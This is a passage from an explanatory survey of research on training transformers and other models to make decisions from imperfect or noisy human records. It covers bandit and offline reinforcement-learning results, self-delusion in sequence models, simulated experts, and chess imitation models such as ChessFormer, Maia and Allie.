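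Dong and colleagues tested DIT on linear bandits with 20 options after training it on 100,000 histories from randomly generated players. It had lower regret than two standard bandit algorithms and slightly higher regret than DPT, which was trained on the optimal labels. Like DPT, it had learned how the options were related, which the standard algorithms ignored.

DIT was also tested on tasks with many steps. In Dark Room, the players who made the training records chose partly at random and earned less than 30% of the best possible reward. Plain imitation did poorly on new goals. DIT started below DPT and Algorithm Distillation but overtook both within 40 episodes. In two simulated robot-control tasks, DIT beat plain imitation in every test, although DPT's labels still gave DPT an advantage in the harder task.

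These players were programs, and in Dark Room they mixed optimal actions with random ones, so the log was sure to contain good actions. Dong and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model could work out near-optimal behaviour from random play alone.

### When rewards are worth more than an expert

Offline reinforcement learning estimates the long-term value of each action from a fixed log and then chooses actions with high estimates. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares it with imitation. The paper examines "conservative" methods, which lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the log, because a few lucky results could otherwise make a bad action look good.

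Their bounds on lost reward, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

imitation: (C − 1)H + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

N is the number of recorded steps, S is the number of possible situations, and H is roughly the length of the task. C measures how well the log covers optimal play. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, its frequency in optimal play divided by its frequency in the log, and C is the largest of these ratios. C is 1 for a log of optimal play, and 1.37 (1/0.73) for a log of a one-step task in which people take the best action 73% of the time.

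More data shrinks every term except (C − 1)H, the loss from copying imperfect people. If the log contains only perfect play, C is 1 and this term disappears. Kumar and colleagues show that no method can then do better than imitation in the worst case.

Recorded rewards can help even when the experts are nearly perfect, if only a few situations are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it has to steer precisely through a narrow doorway. A model trained on rewards can learn that most directions in the room are good enough, while an imitation model uses data to copy the expert's exact route.

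Noisy records can be better than expert ones because they show what happens after a mistake and how to recover. If the records still cover the situations that matter, Kumar and colleagues derive a bound that grows with √H, whereas the bound for imitating an expert grows with H. Their analysis caps total reward at 1, so a bound of √H guarantees nothing by itself, and their experiments are better evidence. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, they compared imitating an expert program with training Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard offline method, on the same amount of data from a noisy version of that program. The success rates were 33% for imitation and 92% for CQL on one task, 17% and 90% on another, and 15% and 86% on the third.

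The results were much closer on demonstrations by skilled people, who controlled a simulated robot hand. After careful tuning, CQL succeeded 78% of the time with a hammer (71% for imitation), 79% with a door (86%) and 74% with a pen (73%). Both methods always failed at a fourth task. Without the tuning, CQL did worse than imitation on the first three. Skilled demonstrations contain little noise to remove, so we can't infer from these results how much rewards would add to a log of ordinary people's decisions.

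### Why one round of improvement may not be enough

Weighting by advantage improves a policy only once, and it measures each action by what the recorded people did next. This can penalise a good first move if most people played badly after it. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and every other sequence loses.

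A player who knew what to do after a diamond would start with one and win every time. But suppose the log comes from people who choose at random. They win 25% of the time after starting with a diamond and 50% after starting with a heart, so the diamond has a negative advantage and DIT's weights would make it less common. Return conditioning would also favour the heart, because two-thirds of the winners started with one.

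Repeating the improvement solves this. The first round makes the later moves better, so the estimated value of starting with a diamond rises and eventually exceeds that of starting with a heart. Kumar and colleagues prove that several rounds can do much better than one in long tasks if the recorded people played badly.

Douglas and colleagues instead have the model play new games and retrain it on the ones it wins. In the card game, a model asked to win starts with a diamond a third of the time. One perfect round of retraining raises this to a half, and a second raises it to two-thirds, because starting with a diamond now wins twice as often as starting with a heart. They prove that the process approaches an optimal policy if the first model gives every action some probability. In tic-tac-toe, two rounds raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83. Unlike offline reinforcement learning, this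 method requires an environment to play in.

### Preferences in place of rewards

Many decisions have no score, but people may still be able to say which of two actions was better. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, train transformers on such comparisons. If somebody prefers action a to action b, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln q(a) − βw ln q(b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The researcher sets β and w. A w below 1 makes the training concentrate on raising the probability of preferred actions, and less on lowering that of rejected ones.

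The loss shows what happens if the judges are noisy. Suppose they prefer a to b with probability σ(κ(v(a) − v(b))), where κ (kappa) measures how reliable they are. With w = 1, the expected loss is lowest when β ln(q(a)/q(b)) equals κ(v(a) − v(b)), so

q(a) ∝ exp((κ/β) v(a))

The model is a logit chooser with λ = κ/β, and β acts like a sampling temperature applied to the judges' noise. How often people took each action no longer matters. But if the judges share a bias, v(a) is the value they perceive rather than the true value, and a small β makes the model follow the bias more consistently. Unlike measured rewards, preferences therefore don't correct a shared bias.

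The method matched DPT in Dark Room when the new task's context was high-quality, and did worse otherwise. In a robot-arm task it beat DPT, even though DPT had rewards and optimal-action labels. Learning from comparisons of whole episodes was harder, because those comparisons don't show which step made the difference.

In these experiments, a program rather than human judges generated the preferences from hidden rewards. When comparing single actions, it favoured those that were better under optimal play. A person who doesn't know how to play optimally couldn't supply such informative comparisons.

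### When people knew more than the log shows

The calculations above assume that the log includes everything relevant that people knew when they chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that in the data economists use, choices often correlate with unobserved causes of the outcomes. For example, if a shopkeeper raises prices before a busy festival that the log doesn't mention, high prices can appear to increase sales.

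*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a sequence model that acts. In the paper's game, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

A model trained on this log gives each box a probability of 50%. Given that the expert has opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the model itself picks box 1 at random, it treats the choice as the expert's and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

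Recording the rewards doesn't solve the problem. Every choice in the log won the prize, so both boxes appear to be worth the same and every advantage is zero.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices that the model made without the expert's information. Write θ for the hidden situation, a for the action and o for what the player sees afterwards. The two ways of updating are

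expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

model's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), so the model can learn from the result of its action but not from having chosen it. In the box game, the model then predicts a 50% chance of a prize until the box is open.

In repeated decisions, self-delusion can make a model stick to a bad choice. Ortega and colleagues use a bandit with five arms and a noisy expert, who picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the model tries arm 3 first and gets no reward. The correct probability that arm 3 is best falls from 20% to 8%. But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies the odds by 6, because the expert picks an arm six times as often when it is the best, so the probability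 rises to 33% instead.

They show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of model. The models that treated their own actions as evidence tended to repeat them, and two of the three settled mainly on a wrong arm. All three models that treated their actions as interventions came to choose mostly the best arm. Six short runs only illustrate the effect, but it follows from the arithmetic. Noise in the expert's choices weakens the delusion, because the factor of 6 would be infinite for a perfect expert and 1 for an expert who chose at random.

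Return conditioning can cause the same kind of error. The model conditions on a high target as if it were evidence that the episode will go well, even though setting the target doesn't make the environment more favourable. In the gambling game, a model given a target of 1 point acts as if the gamble will win.

### Why a log alone can't correct the error

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model to treat its actions as interventions. The model acts and continues from the result. At each step, an expert who knows the hidden situation says what they would have done, and the loss compares the model's prediction with that answer. DPT's training is similar, since its labels come from somebody who knows the task while the actions in its context reveal no private information. If the expert is noisy, the model still learns to copy that noise, but it no longer treats its own actions as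 if the expert had chosen them.

A fixed log can't provide this training. If the model picks a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that starts with the model's action may come from a different hidden situation. Even a log containing every possible sequence wouldn't show which records share a situation. Ortega and colleagues conclude that researchers need assumptions about what the hidden information is, and in 2021 they described the general problem as open.

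The error is small if the rest of the input reveals what the expert knew. A chess position, for example, shows both players the full state of the game. The error is likely to be larger in a log of investment decisions that leaves out what the investors had read.

Douglas and colleagues tested whether training on a model's own actions reduces the delusion. In their padlock game, a player flips one switch at a time until all 15 match a secret code. The code's first ten digits are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code and never need more than 15 moves. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the first ten digits, but it also learns that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping the last five switches.

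When playing alone, the model predicted success far too often after its own guesses. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failed ones marked. The divergence between its predictions of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because more accurate predictions about its guesses didn't reveal the last five digits. The expert records were still valuable, since a model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of the locks.

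## Controlled experiments on simulated decision-makers

Douglas and colleagues could measure the errors in their model's predictions because they had written the padlock game themselves. When researchers use records of real people's decisions, they often don't know which action was best, or whether two people who made the same mistake did so independently. In a simulation, they control which action is best, whether mistakes are independent, and how much noise there is, so they can test the theory one assumption at a time.

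### Five experts with slightly wrong rules

Alongside their chess models, Zhang and colleagues built a toy version of learning from several experts. Each situation is a list of 100 random numbers, with ten possible answers. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of the 100 numbers, and the highest-scoring answer is correct. Five simulated experts use the same rule, but with a random error added to each weight. A linear model then learns from 10,000 examples, each labelled by one expert picked at random.

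The model beat the best of the five experts when the errors in the experts' weights were large and the sampling temperature was low. When the errors were small, the experts mostly agreed, so averaging could remove little error.

Each of these experts always gives the same answer to the same question, unlike a person who takes the better gamble 73% of the time. The variation comes only from differences between experts. A model trained on just one expert would learn that expert's mistakes, and changing the sampling temperature would not remove them.

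The linear model's simplicity may also explain part of the gain. It can't store five separate rules, so it has to fit a compromise, and averaging five sets of weights would shrink their random errors by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Goldberg's regressions had a similar advantage over the psychologists. A transformer that could represent all five rules would depend more on low-temperature sampling.

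### Experts with false beliefs

Abreu and colleagues tested their three kinds of transcendence on a graph of invented facts. They kept the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, an online database, but replaced the names with fictional ones so that no language model could already have been trained on the answers. The graph has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where an invented person died.

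Each simulated expert has its own version of the graph. In the denoising experiment, every fact has the same fixed probability of being correct in an expert's version. If a fact is incorrect, one of the two entities it connects is replaced with a random entity of the same type, such as another country. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs generated from the experts' beliefs, then had it complete each fact.

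With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer. At τ = 1, accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each expert knew. Both results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' propositions.

These experts never contradict themselves either, so the gain depends on how many there are. Suppose that each knows 20% of the facts and that no two share a false belief. Any answer that two experts agree on is correct. An ideal model at low temperature would be right 20% of the time with two experts, 34% with five, 65% with ten and 93% with 20. With 100 experts it would be almost perfect. The trained model probably fell short of this partly because there are a limited number of countries to confuse with the right one, so some experts share false beliefs.

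Temperature can also matter when a model's own attempts become training data. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a model attempted a simulated arithmetic task and learned from an expert's feedback. When the feedback was noisy, sampling the attempts at a high temperature made learning much worse.

**Selection.** In the second experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave the experts different accuracy in each. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. An expert with accuracy s in an area wrote down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α), so a higher α kept experts closer to what they knew.

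Suppose each expert knows 1% of the facts and is wrong about the rest. At α = 1 the experts write only about what they know, so every sentence is true. At α = 0.8 they also write a fifth of their false beliefs, so under 5% of their sentences are true (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2)).

Accuracy rose steadily as α went from 0.8 to 1. With enough experts it was nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but the false beliefs in this experiment came from random substitutions, which pooling alone can remove. The result therefore doesn't show how well selection would work against an error that most people make.

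**Generalisation.** In the third experiment, each expert knew one area and wrote nothing false. Each test question required knowledge from two experts. For example, answering which award a film's screenwriter received might require one expert's knowledge of the screenwriter and another's knowledge of the award. The training data for a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, also included 80,000 two-step facts, but with both steps known to the same expert.

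The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut that always guesses the most common answer of the right type. It had learned nearly all the single facts, so the difficulty was in combining them. More varied wording in the single-fact paragraphs raised the score to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate entity before answering raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that naming the entity turns generalisation back into selection, because some expert could then answer the question at each step.

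The 34% accuracy is lower than their theory suggests. They argue that a learner biased toward simple solutions will combine facts once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a constant for the complexity of the combining rule. There were 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so the condition holds unless the constant is very large. Most answers were wrong, which suggests that the network's bias toward simple solutions is weaker than they assume, or that it favours a different kind of simplicity.

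### Is DPT a posterior sampler?

Lee and colleagues proved that an ideal DPT, trained on optimal-action labels, chooses by posterior sampling. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks do. They count a network as a posterior sampler if its action probabilities have the form

q(a | history) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | history) dθ

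Here θ is the unknown task and p(θ | history) is the result of applying Bayes' rule to some prior. K is a fixed rule for choosing an action once the task is known. In Thompson sampling, K always chooses the best action. The definition allows any prior and any K, so a network can meet it even if its prior differs from that of its training data.

The first condition is that histories with the same sufficient statistic must lead to the same action probabilities. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the task. For a bandit with Gaussian rewards of known variance, it consists of the number of times the player tried each option and the total reward from each. Someone who got 2, 5 and 8 points from an option should therefore act like someone who got 8, 5 and 2, or 5 three times.

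The second condition is the martingale property. Suppose the model generates a continuation of the game from its own predictions of actions and rewards, then recalculates its action probabilities. Each probability may rise or fall, but its average over all possible continuations must equal its current value. In the earlier example, option B had a 40% chance of being best, and trying it once revealed whether it was. After a try, the probability becomes 100% in 40% of cases and 0% in the other 60%, so the average is still 40%.

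The second test requires a model that predicts rewards. DPT doesn't, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. DPT′ predicts the best action and the reward from it. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in a history produced by Thompson sampling, so it needs no optimal-action labels. All three networks were small, with about 50,000 weights in their four layers. They were trained on bandits with Gaussian rewards, bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and linear bandits.

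For the first condition, Chen and colleagues took 5,000 simulated histories and altered each one without changing its sufficient statistic. One change sorted the rounds from lowest to highest reward. The other replaced each option's rewards with new numbers that had the same average, and they did not use it for rewards of 0 or 1. They then tested whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero. This test is lenient because a network passes if its errors cancel out. For the second condition, they generated 5,000 continuations of a single history.

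| Network | Same sufficient statistic | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | Failed every test | Not testable |
| DPT′ | Failed every test | Failed every test |
| GDPT | Failed every test | Failed 78 of 80 tests |

The largest p-value in the middle column is 0.0002, and many are below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The violations are therefore real, but they could still be small. If an option's probability changed by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of three points, 5,000 histories would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹²².

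Transformers normally take order into account, so they might fail only because they treat early and late rounds differently. Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect their output. Sorting therefore had no effect, but the networks still failed the replacement tests, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

The failures in the first set of tests are stronger evidence about how the network handles unusual histories than ordinary ones, because the changed histories were unlike the training data. Real rewards in the Gaussian bandits had a standard deviation of 0.3 around their average, whereas the replacement noise had one of about 0.58. Training also contained practically no histories in which hundreds of rewards arrived in ascending order. An ideal posterior sampler would ignore both differences, but a finite network has had little chance to learn to. The tests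 also assume that the ideal sampler treats rewards as stable and their variance as known. A Bayesian player who suspected that rewards drift over time would have good reason to care about their order.

The martingale result for DPT′ is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfectly trained DPT′ would probably fail the test. Its reward labels always come from the best action, so in the example above it would generate a payout every time it generated a choice of option B. After one generated round, its average probability for B would rise from 40% to 64% (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4). This is the same self-delusion as in the box game. GDPT's failures are more informative because its training pairs each action with an ordinary reward.

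In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, even though their action probabilities differed. Many such differences have little effect on regret. If two options differ by 0.02 points on average, moving ten percentage points of probability to the worse one loses only 0.002 points a round. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a network does posterior sampling, and a designer who wants to interpret its action probabilities as degrees of belief has to check them separately.

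The results show that these networks are not exact posterior samplers. This is consistent with the theorem of Lee and colleagues, which assumes a perfect fit for every possible history. The results don't show whether the networks come close to posterior sampling on ordinary histories, or whether larger networks with more data would come closer.

### What a trained network does instead

If a simulated network isn't doing posterior sampling, researchers can look inside it to find out what it does instead. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer in the style of DPT on two kinds of maze. The network read a record of someone exploring a new maze and then had to choose moves towards the reward.

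In a 5 by 5 grid, the model did almost as well as possible after seeing the reward once. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the model took a shorter one in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. Standard reinforcement-learning methods trained on the same records did much worse, though they started without any experience of similar mazes.

Fang and Rajan found that the network worked out where each square was, calculated the direction from its position to the goal, and moved that way. They could read both position and direction from the network's internal activity. The network still chose correctly when they hid the record of the squares in between, so it did not plan a route.

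The network used a different method in branching mazes with 127 positions. The right move from nearly all positions is back towards the entrance, and only the six positions on the path from the entrance to the reward require a turn into a branch. The network marked the remembered moves that lay on this path and otherwise went back.

Both methods rely on regularities of the training mazes, which critics of Laskin and colleagues suspected was also the case in Dark Room. The methods are more than memorised answers, because they worked in mazes whose positions looked entirely new to the network. But following a compass direction would work poorly in a grid full of walls.

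### Training on regret instead of labels

The networks described so far all learned from recorded actions, whether noisy or optimal. Park and colleagues instead trained transformers to minimise regret directly, without action labels. This is possible in a simulator, where the losses of all the actions are known, because regret depends only on those losses and the model's choices.

Ideally the training would minimise the regret on the worst possible sequence of losses, but finding that sequence is hard. Park and colleagues instead draw N random sequences and give more weight to those with high regret. If R₁ to R_N are the regrets, the version they used in their comparison of settings is the average value of

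Σ wⱼ max(Rⱼ, 0)² / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = max(Rⱼ, 0)ᵏ

If two sequences have regrets of 2 and 4, the plain average of their squares is 10. The formula gives 12 at k = 1 and 13.6 at k = 2, and approaches 16, the worst case, as k grows.

For a single simplified attention layer, Park and colleagues prove that the best solution is a known no-regret algorithm, follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL). It adds up past losses, as follow-the-leader does, but includes a penalty that discourages extreme choices. The proof takes N = 1, so training puts no extra weight on bad cases, and the losses are random rather than chosen by an opponent. The protection against an opponent must therefore come largely from the simplicity of the layer, which at its best setting only adds up past losses. The theorem applies when an action is a point in a ball. For a choice among separate options, they offer a conjecture with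 some numerical support.

They then compared a one-layer model and a four-layer transformer with FTRL and GPT-4, which was among the strongest language models at the time (2024).

| Test | Trained models compared with FTRL | Trained models compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Similar regret | Similar regret |
| Losses with a linear trend | Lower | Lower |
| Losses that follow a wave (four layers) | Lower | Similar |
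| Repeated games | Similar | Higher |
| Two sequences on which GPT-4 failed | Similar | Lower |

The advantage on trends is unsurprising, because the researchers trained the models for those tests on losses with the same kind of trend. The last row is more interesting. In one of its sequences, two actions alternate as the worse choice, which has a loss between 9 and 10, while the loss for the other action shrinks over time. In the second, an opponent sees the model's probabilities and assigns a loss of 10 to the more likely action and zero to the other.

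Against this opponent, a player who puts 90% on one action loses 9 points a round on average. Always playing the better action would lose at most 5, so regret grows by at least 4 points a round. If the player puts 55% on one action instead, regret grows by at least half a point a round. Low regret therefore requires staying close to an even split, which training a model to pick the best action does not particularly encourage. In both sequences, the statistical tests could not rule out that GPT-4's regret grew linearly.

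Training on regret avoids noisy or biased labels because it doesn't use human choices. But it needs the loss of every action in every round, which most records of human decisions don't contain. The experiments show that small transformers can represent a good decision rule, though they might not learn it by imitating people.

### What simulated choosers leave out

The most important simplification in these experiments is the assumption that errors are independent. In the earlier example of 100 experts who each know 20% of the facts, 20 answer a typical question correctly and 80 get it wrong. If more than 20 of those 80 share a misconception, their wrong answer becomes the most common one, and a model at low temperature will give it every time. Only human data can show how common such misconceptions are on a given subject.

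Simulated errors also tend to be equally likely on every question. In the denoising experiment, an expert is as likely to be wrong about one fact as another, whereas people choose more consistently when one option is plainly better. The toy classifier is more realistic in this respect, since its experts disagree mainly when two answers have similar scores. Unlike Spicer and colleagues' participants, none of the simulated experts change their answers with practice.

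The networks were also small, and the effect of size probably differs between the experiments. A larger network might fit the posterior more closely and so pass tests that Chen and colleagues' networks failed. In the knowledge-graph experiments, early trials suggested that a larger model would not help much with two-step questions.

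## Transformers trained on records of human chess games

Chess games provide a very large record of real human mistakes. The website Lichess publishes its users' games, including about a billion from January to October 2023 alone. Each player has a rating, which rises after wins and falls after losses. Chess engines, programs that play far better than any person, can estimate how much each move changes a player's chance of winning, so researchers can tell good moves from bad ones without relying on the players' judgment.

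In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is the logit choice rule with ratings in place of values. A lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

The board position gives nearly all the information needed to work out the best move, but predicting a person's move takes more. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group that developed the Maia series of models, notes that players at the same level differ in style, and that most positions in real games occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones.

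### ChessFormer

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested their propositions about low-temperature sampling on transformers with 50 million parameters, which they called ChessFormers. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models processed games as text, one character at a time, and were given neither the board nor the rules. The result of each game came at the end of its text, so a model couldn't use it to predict the moves.

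Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a leading engine. Zhang and colleagues had estimated the ratings of these levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 from games against Maia bots. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. Even at the lower figure, a player would expect to score 93% against the best players in the 1000 model's training data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. These ratings come from games against weakened engines, which make different mistakes from people, so the models might have done somewhat better or worse against human opponents.

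To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at near-zero temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. In every position they also sampled 100 moves at each of the higher temperatures and had Stockfish evaluate all the moves.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Engine's best move | One of its top three | One of its top five |
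|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Even at near-zero temperature, the model chose the engine's best move less than a third of the time.

The average gain of about 2 percentage points came mostly from a small share of positions. In some of these, the chance of winning rose by more than 5 points. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. At τ = 1 the model sometimes reproduces one of these blunders, which can be enough to decide a game.

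The theory's propositions assume that all the experts face the same situations, but the chess games in the experiment rarely share a position after about move 15. Any majority vote is therefore mostly among people who faced similar positions. Zhang and colleagues show that the model's internal representations group positions partly by who is winning, which is evidence that it can relate similar positions.

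The propositions also concern the probabilities of whole moves, while the ChessFormers generate moves one character at a time. Suppose one rook move has a 35% probability, four knight moves have 10% each, and the rest is spread over other pieces. If the temperature applies to each character in turn, as is standard, a model with a temperature near zero starts with "N" for knight, because the knight moves add up to 40%, and so plays a knight move even though the rook move is the most popular.

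### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If stronger players choose the same moves more often, including the same mistakes, a majority vote has less noise to remove.

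To check this, they measured the entropy of people's moves in each position. Entropy is higher when people spread their choices over more moves. As they predicted, average entropy was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500.

But they could only measure it in the about 3,000 positions in each dataset that occurred more than 100 times in a million games. These are mostly openings and simple endgames. Several opening moves may be equally good, so players can choose different ones without making a mistake. The serious blunders probably happen in the middle of the game, where most positions are unique.

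There are also only three datasets, and they differ in many ways besides the rating cap. The two models that improved stopped at about 1500, and the third did not get past that rating either. A limit on how well a 50-million-parameter network can play without seeing the board would produce the same pattern. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish these explanations.

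### The Maia models

The Maia project instead aims to predict people's moves, including their mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the first version, which consisted of nine networks, each trained on games by players in a different rating band from 1100 to 1900. They were convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer.

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that Maia predicted a person's exact move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 38% for Stockfish. When a person made a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicted that exact blunder over 25% of the time. A typical position has 20 or more legal moves, so a random guess would be right at most about 5% of the time. Many blunders are therefore predictable from the position, which makes them more like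 shared biases than random slips.

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. It sorts ratings into eleven bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a list of numbers for each band. These numbers influence what the network's attention layers pick out from the position. They trained the network on 169 million games.

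Maia-2 had an average perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so a value of 4.07 means Maia-2 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely moves.

Because one network covers all ratings, Tang and colleagues could change the rating while keeping the position fixed. In about 22% of positions, the network predicted a mistake at low ratings and the best move at every rating above some threshold. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of cases, compared with at most 6% for the opponent's rating.

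Maia-3, the current version, comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*. (Their design has nothing to do with the ChessFormers of 2024, despite the name.) It treats the 64 squares of the board as the items in its input, and also sees the seven previous positions. It represents a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, one "weak" and one "strong":

e(k) = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

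A rating of 1500 is therefore a mix of 70% weak and 30% strong. The network can apply what it learns at one rating to every other rating, which helps at ratings with few games. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, the network can imitate ratings from 600 to 2600.

Monroe and colleagues compared several models on the same 884,049 positions from human games:

| Model | Human moves predicted |
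|---|---|
| The nine original Maia networks, using the closest rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, a transformer that reads the whole game | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-2 learned from slower games than those in this test, which may have lowered its score. Even an ideal model would score far below 100% because human choices are noisy.

Maia-3 predicted moves substantially better when given the seven earlier positions. These positions hardly matter for finding the best move, but the player's plans and weaknesses can be inferred from them, much as a bandit player's type can be inferred from their earlier choices.

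### How strongly the imitators play

A model that predicts 1100-rated players well might not play at 1100 itself. Anderson and colleagues say that each of the original Maias plays above the level of the players it learned from. They compare playing the weakest one to playing a committee of 1100-rated players who average out each other's unusual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for ChessFormer. The Lichess bot *maia1* learned only from players rated about 1100, but its page showed a rating of 1582 in slow games.

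The best measurements come from Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024; the first author is a different Zhang). Allie has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million fast games. Like Maia-3, it represents each player's rating as a blend of two vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think before playing it, and who will win.

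Zhang, Jacob and colleagues put four versions of Allie on Lichess, along with the original Maia networks, and 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. The table shows the estimated strength of each system against opponents at the two ends of the rating range. Every system except the second version of Allie was designed to match its opponent's rating.

| System | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 |
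|---|---|---|
| Original Maia networks | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled at τ = 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie set to 2500, always playing the most probable move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with more search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

When sampled at τ = 1, the model played close to the target rating when imitating 1100-rated players, but fell 364 points short when imitating 2500-rated players. A rating of 2500 is higher than that of 99.6% of Lichess players.

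Against the strongest opponents, the first two versions of Allie had the same rating setting and differed only in how they drew their moves. Choosing the most probable move added 124 points, which was still not enough to reach 2500. This was a much smaller gain than ChessFormer's, which is consistent with the idea that strong players' moves contain less noise to remove. (The 1799 in the table understates that version's strength, because a 700-point lead already means scoring about 98%, so games against beginners can't measure a much larger lead.)

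Allie needed search to play at a rating near 2500. It explored possible continuations and judged them by its own predictions of who would win. It had learned to make these predictions from the results of human games, without an engine's help. They matched actual results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations did, though Allie also had the players' ratings, which Stockfish lacks. It worked better for Allie to search longer in positions where people would think longer than to spread the same total search evenly.

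The version with search uses recorded rewards, since the results of games show which positions are worth reaching. But it differs from the other versions both in using results and in looking ahead, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Looking ahead is also unusually easy in chess because the rules determine exactly what position follows each move, while records of investments or medical decisions don't provide a way to work out exactly what would follow each choice.

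The training labels also matter. Monroe and colleagues trained a larger network of the Maia-3 type on games an engine had played against itself, using the moves the engine favoured after searching as labels. The network reached a rating of 2374 by playing its most probable move without searching. That rating comes from a tournament between programs, so it isn't directly comparable with Allie's, but it shows that a single pass through such a network can produce strong play if the labels are good enough.

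### Strong players and Go

If strong players calculate things that a network misses, an engine's calculations should help predict their moves. Carlson (2026) tested this in *Matilda*. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probability, and a small additional network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities.

This reduced the cross-entropy loss by 4.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 22% for those above 3000. In the top group, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 61% to 68%. The improvement was largest where the move Maia-3 predicted as most likely had a tactical flaw that the player avoided. Training the same system without the engine's evaluations showed that the evaluations were responsible for the gain.

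Between 2500 and 2800 the improvement was under 1%. Carlson supplied engine evaluations for nearly all games above 2800 but only for the slower games below it, which were about 6% of the total, so this result doesn't establish that calculation matters only above 2800. The steady rise above 2800 is better evidence, although the top group had only 105 players.

Carlson found the same general pattern in Go, starting from a network that imitates human Go players, so the result is less likely to be specific to chess.

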